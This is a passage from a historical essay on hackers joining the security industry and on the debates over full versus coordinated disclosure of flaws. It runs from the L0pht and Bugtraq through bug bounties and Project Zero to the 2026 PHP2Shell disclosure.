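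People who took the jobs said they could do the puzzle-solving they loved for a good salary and without fear of prison. Goggans had made a similar point in 1991, when he told Spitz that nobody wanted to be "a 40-year-old hacker living in fear of the Secret Service". One hacker whom Goerzen and Coleman interviewed added that learning how to break things had taught them how vulnerable things were, and that many felt a duty to help repair them.

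Those are good reasons for a person to take a job, but they don't answer the objection that a field loses something when all its best critics do so. Goerzen and Coleman accept much of the case for professional hackers, but conclude that many hackers "lost their oppositional edge" after entering industry in the 2000s. In the We're In podcast episode *Gabriella Coleman on Anonymous, hacker history and the evolution of infosec*, Coleman says the hacker spirit dies when hackers are no longer willing to speak up.

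Thomas had more reason than most to resent the merger, since he lost both his site and his job. But the title of his 2023 memoir, *Space Rogue: How the Hackers Known as L0pht Changed the World*, suggests he doesn't regard the group's work as wasted. He was less positive about the results in *A disaster foretold*, where he said, "We have the same security problems," and added that there was a lot more money involved.

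### Dan Geer loses his job

In September 2003 @stake had to deal with a critical report co-written by its own chief technology officer, Dan Geer, a respected security specialist who had not been a member of the L0pht. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, which he wrote with six other experts, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. If nearly every computer runs the same system, an attack that works on one will work on nearly all of them, much as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. The report also argued that Microsoft made its products unnecessarily complex by tying them closely together to keep customers from leaving, and it urged governments to avoid depending on one system.

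Microsoft was a client of @stake. The report came out on 24 September, and @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there as of the day before. The company said it had not approved his part in the report and did not share the report's opinions. Microsoft denied any involvement in the decision.

The company's account deserves some weight, because an employer could reasonably want to hear about such a report before it was published. A chief technology officer speaks for a firm more than a junior researcher does, and clients could easily have taken the report for @stake's own opinion. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which published it, represented some of Microsoft's competitors and had opposed Microsoft in antitrust disputes.

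@stake could have said that Geer had written in a personal capacity, or reprimanded him for not asking first. Instead it let him go within a day of publication, which showed the rest of the staff that they could lose their jobs for criticising a major client. Microsoft did not need to ask for this, because @stake already knew that Microsoft was a paying client.

The report's subject also matters. @stake had published flaws in particular Microsoft products and kept the people who found them. Microsoft could fix those flaws without losing customers, but fixing Geer's complaint would have meant giving up some of its hold on the market. Goerzen and Coleman similarly observe that the business model of large online platforms may be their most important vulnerability, but is usually outside what they pay security researchers to examine. An outside consultancy was supposed to be freer than a vendor's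 own staff, but in this case it wasn't much freer.

Geer's report was public, and the news that he had lost his job over it probably brought it more readers. He was also senior enough to find other work. An unknown consultant with the same opinion would have had more to fear and would have been much less likely to make the newspapers. Outsiders can't know how many reports @stake's other employees decided not to write.

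### What the insiders achieved

Symantec, a large maker of antivirus software, bought @stake in 2004, so @stake could no longer claim to be independent of companies that sold security products. Symantec later stopped selling L0phtCrack, and its original developers bought it back in 2009. Wysopal and another former L0pht member, Christien Rioux, had founded Veracode in 2006 to check other companies' programs for flaws. Veracode turned part of the L0pht's work into a routine service, but it reported its findings to customers, whereas the L0pht had often made them public.

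The clearest change took place at Microsoft. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft began hiring people it had recently treated as enemies. A L0pht member described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One of the people it hired was Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake and belonged to the Boston hacker scene. She started BlueHat, a conference where hackers explained security problems to Microsoft's staff. She also worked on a major 2004 update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, so users got some protection without having to do anything.

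It is hard to say how much of this the hackers caused. Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through computers running Microsoft software in 2001 and cost its customers a lot of money. Angry customers are harder for a company to ignore than rude messages on a mailing list. But the hackers had spent years explaining what was wrong, so Microsoft knew whom to ask when it wanted help. The outside campaign and the hiring depended on each other, since insiders can more easily win arguments about money when outsiders are making the company look bad.

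Others went into government. Mudge worked for a contractor and then for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where he ran a programme called Cyber Fast Track. It gave small, quick grants to independent researchers, including hackers who could never have managed the usual paperwork. This was a good use of his position as an insider, because it gave independent researchers some of the money that normally goes to people in large organisations.

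Insiders did less well with harms that don't come from a technical flaw. Alex Stamos, who had worked at @stake, later became Facebook's chief security officer. In a 2019 speech to security researchers, he said that the vast majority of people harmed by technology are harmed by "abuse", by which he meant hurting someone with a product that is working as designed. Goerzen and Coleman's examples include child pornography, trolling and men who hound their former partners. The field had spent most of its effort on break-ins. Stamos wanted it to include more people affected by abuse and to work with social scientists.

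Shostack's one objection to Goerzen and Coleman's history is that it dates concern about surveillance and the targeting of activists too late. In the mid-1990s the cypherpunks, who promoted encryption as a defence against surveillance, were already working on both problems, and many of them were also hackers. Banks and software companies paid to keep intruders out of their computers, and that work became an industry. Groups such as Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto whose founder took some inspiration from the Cult of the Dead Cow, took on much of the rest. Citizen Lab uses professional security methods to investigate companies and governments that spy on dissidents, who would otherwise find it hard to pay for such help.

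## Bugtraq and the dispute over publishing flaws in full

Scott Chasin, a co-founder of Comsec, started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993, when the company was close to failing. Anyone could post the full details of a flaw there, and for most of the next ten years it was the best-known place for full disclosure. Posting stopped around 2020, and a new owner revived the list in August 2026. By then, many people who might once have posted there could get paid for what they knew.

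### A public answer to CERT

In 1993 people usually reported flaws to CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT checked each report, told the vendor, and published an advisory once there was a fix. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, a 2001 article for a news site, the security specialist Bruce Schneier recalled that vendors sometimes had years to act and no reason to hurry. The advisories could also be too vague to help administrators understand an attack.

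Chasin opened Bugtraq on 5 November with a message in which he explained that the list was for preventing break-ins. According to Goerzen and Coleman, the first archived post concerned a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the hacker who wrote the post for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". People with NASA and university email addresses were soon discussing flaws with independent hackers.

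Bugtraq subscribers also argued about whether to publish flaws in full. In November 1994, one claimed that publication got flaws fixed faster. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, said he had seen no evidence of that, and that vendors' staff had told him publication sometimes led them to release fixes with less testing. In *full disclosure*, der Mouse (1994) replied that people who talk only to vendors get a one-sided view. In *Re: full disclosure*, Spafford (1994) objected to publishing exploit instructions immediately, but he wasn't asking for permanent silence.

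Within a day, John DiMarco, a subscriber at the University of Toronto, suggested a compromise he called "time-lapsed full disclosure" (quoted in Siebert, 1994, *Re: In reply to comments about new policy*). He wanted people to announce a flaw together with its fix, wait perhaps a few weeks before explaining how to exploit it, and never post ready-made attack scripts. Many researchers now do something close to this, so companies did not simply force delayed publication on hackers later.

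On 5 June 1995, Chasin began approving messages before they went out, because of what he called a "ridiculous amount of noise". Moderators later used this approval step to block credit card numbers and exploits containing hidden malicious code. Elias Levy, who called himself Aleph One, took over in May 1996 after the list had stopped working for a while. In *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (aleph1, 1996), he promised to keep the same charter and rules. Bugtraq had about 2,500 subscribers in May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000.

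In Aleph One (1999), *Administrivia*, Levy suggested that finders give the vendor a week or two to reply and then a reasonable time to fix the flaw, with extensions for vendors acting in good faith. Finders could go straight to the list if they couldn't reach the vendor, if nobody maintained the product any more, or if attackers were already using the flaw. But he would rather they skipped the vendor than kept a flaw to themselves. The full disclosure that Levy, its best-known moderator, recommended was therefore often coordinated disclosure with a short deadline that the finder chose.

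### Microsoft's case against "information anarchy"

When the Code Red worm spread in summer 2001, some people blamed the security company eEye, which had published details of the Microsoft flaw that the worm used. That October, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, widened the complaint in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), attacking the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws.

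Culp named five recent worms and wrote that each had used a flaw with widely published instructions. Some of their makers had even copied file names and code. He then rejected the usual reasons for publishing:

- Administrators don't need to understand a flaw to install a fix, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin.
- Publication hadn't persuaded users to protect themselves. In some cases a fix had been available for as much as a year before the worm struck.
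- If talking openly about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect customers.

Levy (2001) had already defended eEye in August, in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*. He pointed out that Code Red's author had adapted an earlier worm that exploited a different Microsoft flaw, whose details nobody had published. Code Red also used a more sophisticated attack than the one eEye had described. Levy accepted that the announcement of the flaw had triggered the worm, but thought Microsoft's own advisory was as likely to be responsible as eEye's.

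Levy has the better evidence on Code Red because he compared the worm with the advisory, which Culp's essay does not do. But Levy examined only one of the five worms, and Culp may have been right that other worm writers copied published code. Neither man was neutral, since Levy was chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, which owned Bugtraq, and Culp's employer, Microsoft, would have faced less embarrassment if fewer people had published its flaws.

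To compare the two policies, Schneier imagined a graph of the danger from a flaw over time and called the area under the line the "window of exposure". The aim is to minimize that area, so a large danger that ends quickly may be better than a small one that lasts for years.

Suppose five criminals know of a flaw in Halden's website. If nobody else hears of it and Halden takes 200 days to fix it, the exposure is 5 × 200, or 1,000 criminal-days. If Ines publishes everything, 100 criminals might start using the flaw, but an embarrassed Halden might fix it in five days, for a total of 500, which makes publishing safer. But if the flaw is in software that schools install themselves, and they take another 30 days to update, the total rises to 3,500. These numbers treat every criminal as equally dangerous, but they show why Culp's point about uninstalled fixes was his strongest, since pressing a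 vendor for fixes does little good if its customers don't install them.

Schneier still thought full disclosure had helped much more than it hurt, because it had pushed vendors to fix flaws they used to ignore. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice. He also agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody could easily repair. AI companies now make a similar argument about jailbreaks. The two men mainly disagreed about whether the public should get the technical details and demonstration code once the vendor had received fair warning.

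### The rules @stake helped to write

On 8 November 2001 Microsoft and five security companies, including @stake, announced a coalition against full disclosure. Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* that members would leave exploit details out of their first public notice of a flaw and wait 30 days before releasing more. The plan's chief architect was @stake's Chris Wysopal, formerly Weld Pond of the L0pht. An anonymous reader titled a comment under the article "l0pht like the other members has sold his soul."

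Levy called the coalition an "information cartel". During the 30 days, members could give details to the police, to organisations that protect infrastructure, and to others bound by enforceable rules. Poulsen read this last group as including other members and clients who had signed an NDA. A bank that paid @stake might therefore learn the details of a flaw a month before a school with no security consultant. Christopher Klaus, whose company ISS was also a member, denied that they were forming a secret society, but he did not remove the commercial advantage Levy was complaining about.

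Wysopal promised that the rules would be as strict for vendors as for researchers. He made some effort to keep that promise in the draft he wrote with Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, set out these steps:

1. The vendor acknowledges the report within seven days.
2. It sends the finder an update every seven days, unless they agree on something else.
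3. It tries to fix the flaw within 30 days, and explains itself if it can't.
4. After the fix comes out, it may ask the finder to hold back details that would help attackers for up to 30 more days.
5. It credits any finder who has followed the process.

If the vendor missed the deadline, the finder was supposed to work with a coordinator, such as CERT, to announce the flaw. The draft also warned vendors not to assume that secrecy would prevent attacks, because attackers can often work out a flaw by studying the fix. These terms were fairer than critics had feared. Their weakness was that finders were expected to keep extending the deadline for a vendor that seemed to be acting in good faith, with no final date.

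In *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, one critic called the coalition a publicity scam and accused Wysopal of inconsistency because he had earlier helped with RFPolicy, a set of disclosure rules written by a hacker. But that earlier work also suggests that Wysopal wanted agreed rules before Microsoft was involved.

Christey and Wysopal soon withdrew the draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force. According to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, they did so because that body sets technical standards and did not want to regulate people's behaviour. The Organization for Internet Safety, a group of vendors and security companies, then took up the work. *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (Fisher, 2003) described the group's version as a voluntary plan under which researchers would keep quiet and follow a strict protocol. Coombs objected that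 some companies and researchers earned their living from such a process, and wrote that "the economic interests of the few do not outweigh the interests of the many".

### Symantec and the rival list

Symantec completed its purchase of SecurityFocus, including Bugtraq, on 6 August 2002. Many hackers accused Levy of selling out, although he had stopped moderating the list the previous October. Len Rose had started a more lightly moderated list, Full-Disclosure, on 9 July, about a week before the press reported the sale. This timing casts doubt on the common description of Full-Disclosure as a protest against the sale. Rose may have heard rumours, but subscribers were already complaining that Bugtraq had changed for the worse.

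The sale to Symantec gave critics new reasons to complain. Moderators stopped approving posts at weekends, and information from some delayed posts went into DeepSight, a service that Symantec sold. If DeepSight's customers got that information first, volunteers who thought they were warning everyone were giving paying customers a head start. This use of delayed posts is better evidence of selling out than the sale itself, because an owner could have sold to Symantec and still sent out every post promptly.

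### Hackers who wanted less published

The anti-security movement of the early 2000s objected to Bugtraq for nearly the opposite reason. Its members thought white hats were publishing too much. As Goerzen and Coleman explain, many of them believed that only underground hackers should know how to exploit flaws. Once somebody posted an exploit, vendors fixed the flaw, and the hackers who had kept it to themselves lost a way to break into systems. Beginners used the exploit to cause trouble, and security companies used the alarm to sell protection.

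Some members urged others to break into white hats' computers in a campaign called "Project Mayhem", after the film *Fight Club*. The attackers read some victims' private messages. They succeeded so often that professionals came to treat being hacked as a rite of passage rather than a humiliation, because it showed that somebody was important enough to attack.

Similar attacks continued for years. In July 2009 hackers using the name Anti-Sec replaced pictures on the image-hosting site ImageShack with a manifesto against full disclosure. Later that month, on the eve of the Black Hat conference, another group attacked the former hacker Kevin Mitnick and published passwords and private messages stolen from the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who still gave his talk at the conference.

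The movement was right that some companies profited from fear and that published exploits helped unskilled attackers. But it wanted people to rely on the discretion of hackers who were breaking into strangers' computers. By Levy's account, several exploits had already leaked from small private groups, so even a well-meaning elite would have struggled to keep its secrets.

An NDA would satisfy half of the anti-security movement's complaint, because it stops a professional from publishing but not from making money. A hobbyist who accuses a paid jailbreaker of hiding techniques wants them published, which an anti-security hacker would oppose, even if both call the jailbreaker a sellout.

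### "No More Free Bugs"

At the CanSecWest conference in Vancouver in March 2009, the respected researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov announced a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". They argued that vendors paid their own staff to find flaws, so flaws clearly had a value, and outsiders should stop giving them to vendors for free.

Miller had just won $5,000 in the conference's hacking contest with a flaw in Apple's Safari browser. He had found it before the previous year's contest and saved it because he could win only once. This was reasonable, since Apple would not pay him, but it left Safari's users without a fix for at least a year. It also shows that researchers can keep a finding secret before any buyer asks them to.

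Better offers already existed. In 2007 Miller had described selling an exploit for Linux software to a US government buyer for $50,000. Brokers such as Zerodium, which opened in 2015, later bought exploits and supplied them mainly to governments. An exploit is worth most while the vendor doesn't know about it, so these buyers had reason to forbid publication. But other buyers, including the Zero Day Initiative, reported flaws to the vendor and eventually published an advisory.

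Vendors responded by offering bounties to researchers who reported flaws. Google started paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010, and Microsoft launched its first programmes in 2013. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens, in *Bounty Everything* (2022), describe how such programmes can make payment depend on secrecy. A researcher may have to wait for the company's permission to publish, and in a private programme may never get it. These terms can give a company time to repair a flaw, but can also help it avoid the repair, or at least the publicity.

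Uber used its bounty programme to hide a data breach. In 2016 two hackers copied data on 57 million people, and the company paid them $100,000 through the programme. The hackers signed NDAs that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, over the cover-up. The payment was for extortion rather than an ordinary report, but Uber could present it as a bounty because people were used to bounties that required confidentiality.

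### What happened to free iPhone jailbreaks

Jailbreaking an iPhone means removing Apple's limits on what software it can run. Hobbyists began jailbreaking iPhones in 2007, and for several years they released free tools that millions of people used. In July 2011 Nicholas Allegra, a student known as Comex, released a version of JailbreakMe that used flaws in the iPhone's software to jailbreak a phone when its owner visited a web page. Criminals could have used the same flaws to take over phones, and Apple fixed them nine days later. Allegra also offered his own fix, but only people with jailbroken phones could install it.

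The following month Allegra announced that he would become an intern at Apple. He later worked at Google, as did George Hotz, who had become famous at 17 for unlocking the first iPhone. The money on offer for exploits grew at the same time:

| Year | Zerodium's top offer for an iPhone exploit | Apple's top bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1 million | None |
| 2016 | $1.5 million | $200,000, for invited researchers |
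| 2019 | $2 million | $1 million, open to anyone |

Zerodium's first offer was a million dollars for a jailbreak that worked through a web page or text message. It announced a winner in November 2015 but did not publish the method. Allegra had given away a fairly similar jailbreak four years earlier. His relied on different flaws and targeted a phone that was easier to attack, so the two weren't worth the same, but few people could ignore an offer that large.

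Free jailbreaks became rarer. Many of the later ones relied on flaws that Apple had already fixed, so they worked only for people who had put off updating. The decline was probably due in part to buyers paying for exploits. But free jailbreaks would have become rarer anyway, because Apple had made its phones much harder to attack and had added some of the features that people used to jailbreak their phones to get.

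Public knowledge of iPhone flaws declined less than the supply of jailbreaking tools. In December 2017 Ian Beer, a Google employee, published an exploit for a version of the iPhone's software soon after Apple had fixed the flaws, and hobbyists built jailbreaks on it. In 2019 a pseudonymous researcher, axi0mX, released a free exploit called checkm8 that worked on several generations of iPhone. The flaw was in permanent code, so Apple couldn't fix it in phones it had already sold. Salaried and unpaid researchers could still publish their findings unless they sold them to Zerodium.

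### Deadlines that the vendor doesn't control

Google's security staff complained in July 2010 that vendors were using "responsible" disclosure to delay repairs, "sometimes for years". According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010), they thought critical flaws should be fixed within 60 days. That month Microsoft renamed the practice "coordinated disclosure", which no longer implied that anyone who disagreed was irresponsible. But Microsoft's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure bringing balance to the force* (2010) still asked finders to be flexible and set no deadline for the company.

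In 2014 Google created Project Zero, a team of paid researchers who look for flaws in any company's widely used products. It gave vendors 90 days before publishing the details. This deadline soon led to a dispute. In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft (2015) had asked Google to wait, and said the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

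Microsoft had a good point about those two days, since a short delay would have done the public little harm. Google seems to have accepted it, because the next month it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that were about to release a fix. It later began waiting another 30 days after a timely fix before publishing technical details, so that users could update. Wysopal's coalition had proposed the same delay in 2001, but under Google's policy the finder enforced the deadline.

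By Google's figures, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Project Zero in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Other changes may have helped, and Google was assessing its own policy, but 52 days is far less than the years some vendors once took. Project Zero's staff also publish a great deal because their employer wants them to, which suggests that taking a salary doesn't inevitably silence researchers.

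### How Bugtraq ended and came back

Bugtraq ended through neglect, and the date is uncertain. Jericho (2021), in *Saving Bugtraq*, dates the last post to 26 July 2019. But the archive contains posts from February 2020, and Symantec stopped updating the list's companion flaw database in July 2019, so Jericho may have confused the end of those updates with the end of the list. Symantec most likely stopped approving messages in February 2020 without telling anyone.

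Broadcom bought a large part of Symantec in November 2019, and Accenture took over the part that included Bugtraq in April 2020. On 15 January 2021, the administrators wrote on Bugtraq that resources for the list "have not been prioritized" and that this would be the last message. Two days later, after an outcry, Accenture Security promised in *On Second Thought* (2021) to keep the list running. No more posts appeared for over five years.

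Meanwhile, Bugtraq's old web address went up for sale at $175,000, and the researcher Jonathan Brossard tried to raise the money from the public. One saved copy of his appeal, *Restore SecurityFocus & Bugtraq*, shows $218 from four donors. He still obtained the address, and in August 2026 he relaunched the list at the DEF CON hacker conference. Bugtraq (2026) promised free access and "no commercial agenda", and sought volunteer moderators.

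Hackaday's *This Week In Security* links Bugtraq's slow death to the rise of bug bounties and other social changes. Bounties probably drew away some posts, but they can't fully explain the decline, because other open lists survived. Full-Disclosure closed in March 2014 after a researcher demanded large deletions and threatened legal action, but a new host restarted it within a week. In May 2026, *Security Mailing List Archive* showed Apple sending security notices to Full-Disclosure. The oss-security list, which covers open-source software, carried 200 messages in the first 17 days of August 2026, according to Openwall's *oss-security mailing list* (2026). Jericho notes that researchers could also post on GitHub and several exploit sites. Bugtraq mattered less once researchers had other places to publish, and its corporate owners had little reason to maintain it.

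### What the public can still read

MITRE's public catalogue of flaws, known as CVE, started in 1999 with 321 entries. By 2025 it was adding roughly 48,000 a year, partly because there was more software and more people were reporting flaws. An entry may contain only a sentence or two, much like the CERT advisories that Bugtraq's first members disliked. The explanation is often on another page, which can disappear. Brossard counted more than 120,000 dead links to Bugtraq's old website in the US government's flaw database. He warned that this history could be "lost forever", but acknowledged in the same appeal that copies of the archives survived elsewhere.

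The public can also lose a source of information about flaws for reasons unrelated to hackers taking money. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, reported that the US cybersecurity agency would stop publishing its weekly round-up of flaws on 28 September, as it told other agencies to concentrate on flaws that posed a real risk. The public lost a convenient summary but not the underlying records.

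The most valuable details are harder to get. Few people now give away a complete, working attack on an up-to-date phone. Flaws in a company's own website may also stay secret, because the company can fix them without asking customers to install anything, and a bounty contract can stop the finder from ever describing them. The same is true of most chatbots, since they run on their makers' computers. Nobody can count the unpublished reports, so the growth of public databases doesn't prove that valuable details are still being published as often as before.

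Vendors still have to announce fixes for software that customers install themselves, and other people still publish working attacks on it. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in Help Net Security that exploit code for a serious flaw in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, was online while almost 22,000 servers were still vulnerable. In December, The Hacker News' *Critical vBulletin Flaw Gets Public Exploit for Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) described a public demonstration of how to take over servers running vBulletin forum software, though no one had confirmed any attacks using it. Such code helps defenders check their systems, but it also endangers everyone who has not updated, as Culp argued.

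A group of flaws called PHP2Shell shows how complicated coordinated disclosure had become by autumn 2026. The flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and could let a stranger run programs on those websites' servers. Moussouris (2026) reconstructed the events in *PHP2Shell*. The security company Calif reported the first flaw through an OpenAI programme on 11 August, another company, Wiz, sent a report on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more attack methods on 18 September. PHP's developers prepared fixes and shared them privately with organisations that distribute the software.

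The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks. On 20 October their catalogue numbers leaked, and PHP moved its release forward by a day. Half an hour later Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, released the fix to its customers more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had acted because attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit and accused Chainguard of breaking the agreement on its own.

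The public got the fixes 71 days after the first report, within Project Zero's 90-day deadline, along with a frank account from the PHP Foundation of what had gone wrong. Bugtraq's founders would probably have been pleased with that much detail. But Chainguard's customers got protection a few hours before everyone else, a small version of the advantage Levy had feared in 2001.

Lorenc also said that after a researcher mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, his team used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night. In 1994 DiMarco could propose announcing a flaw weeks before explaining it, because most readers couldn't work out the details themselves. If an AI model can work them out overnight, a vague warning protects users for much less time, and researchers may have to keep even the flaw's existence secret until a fix is ready.
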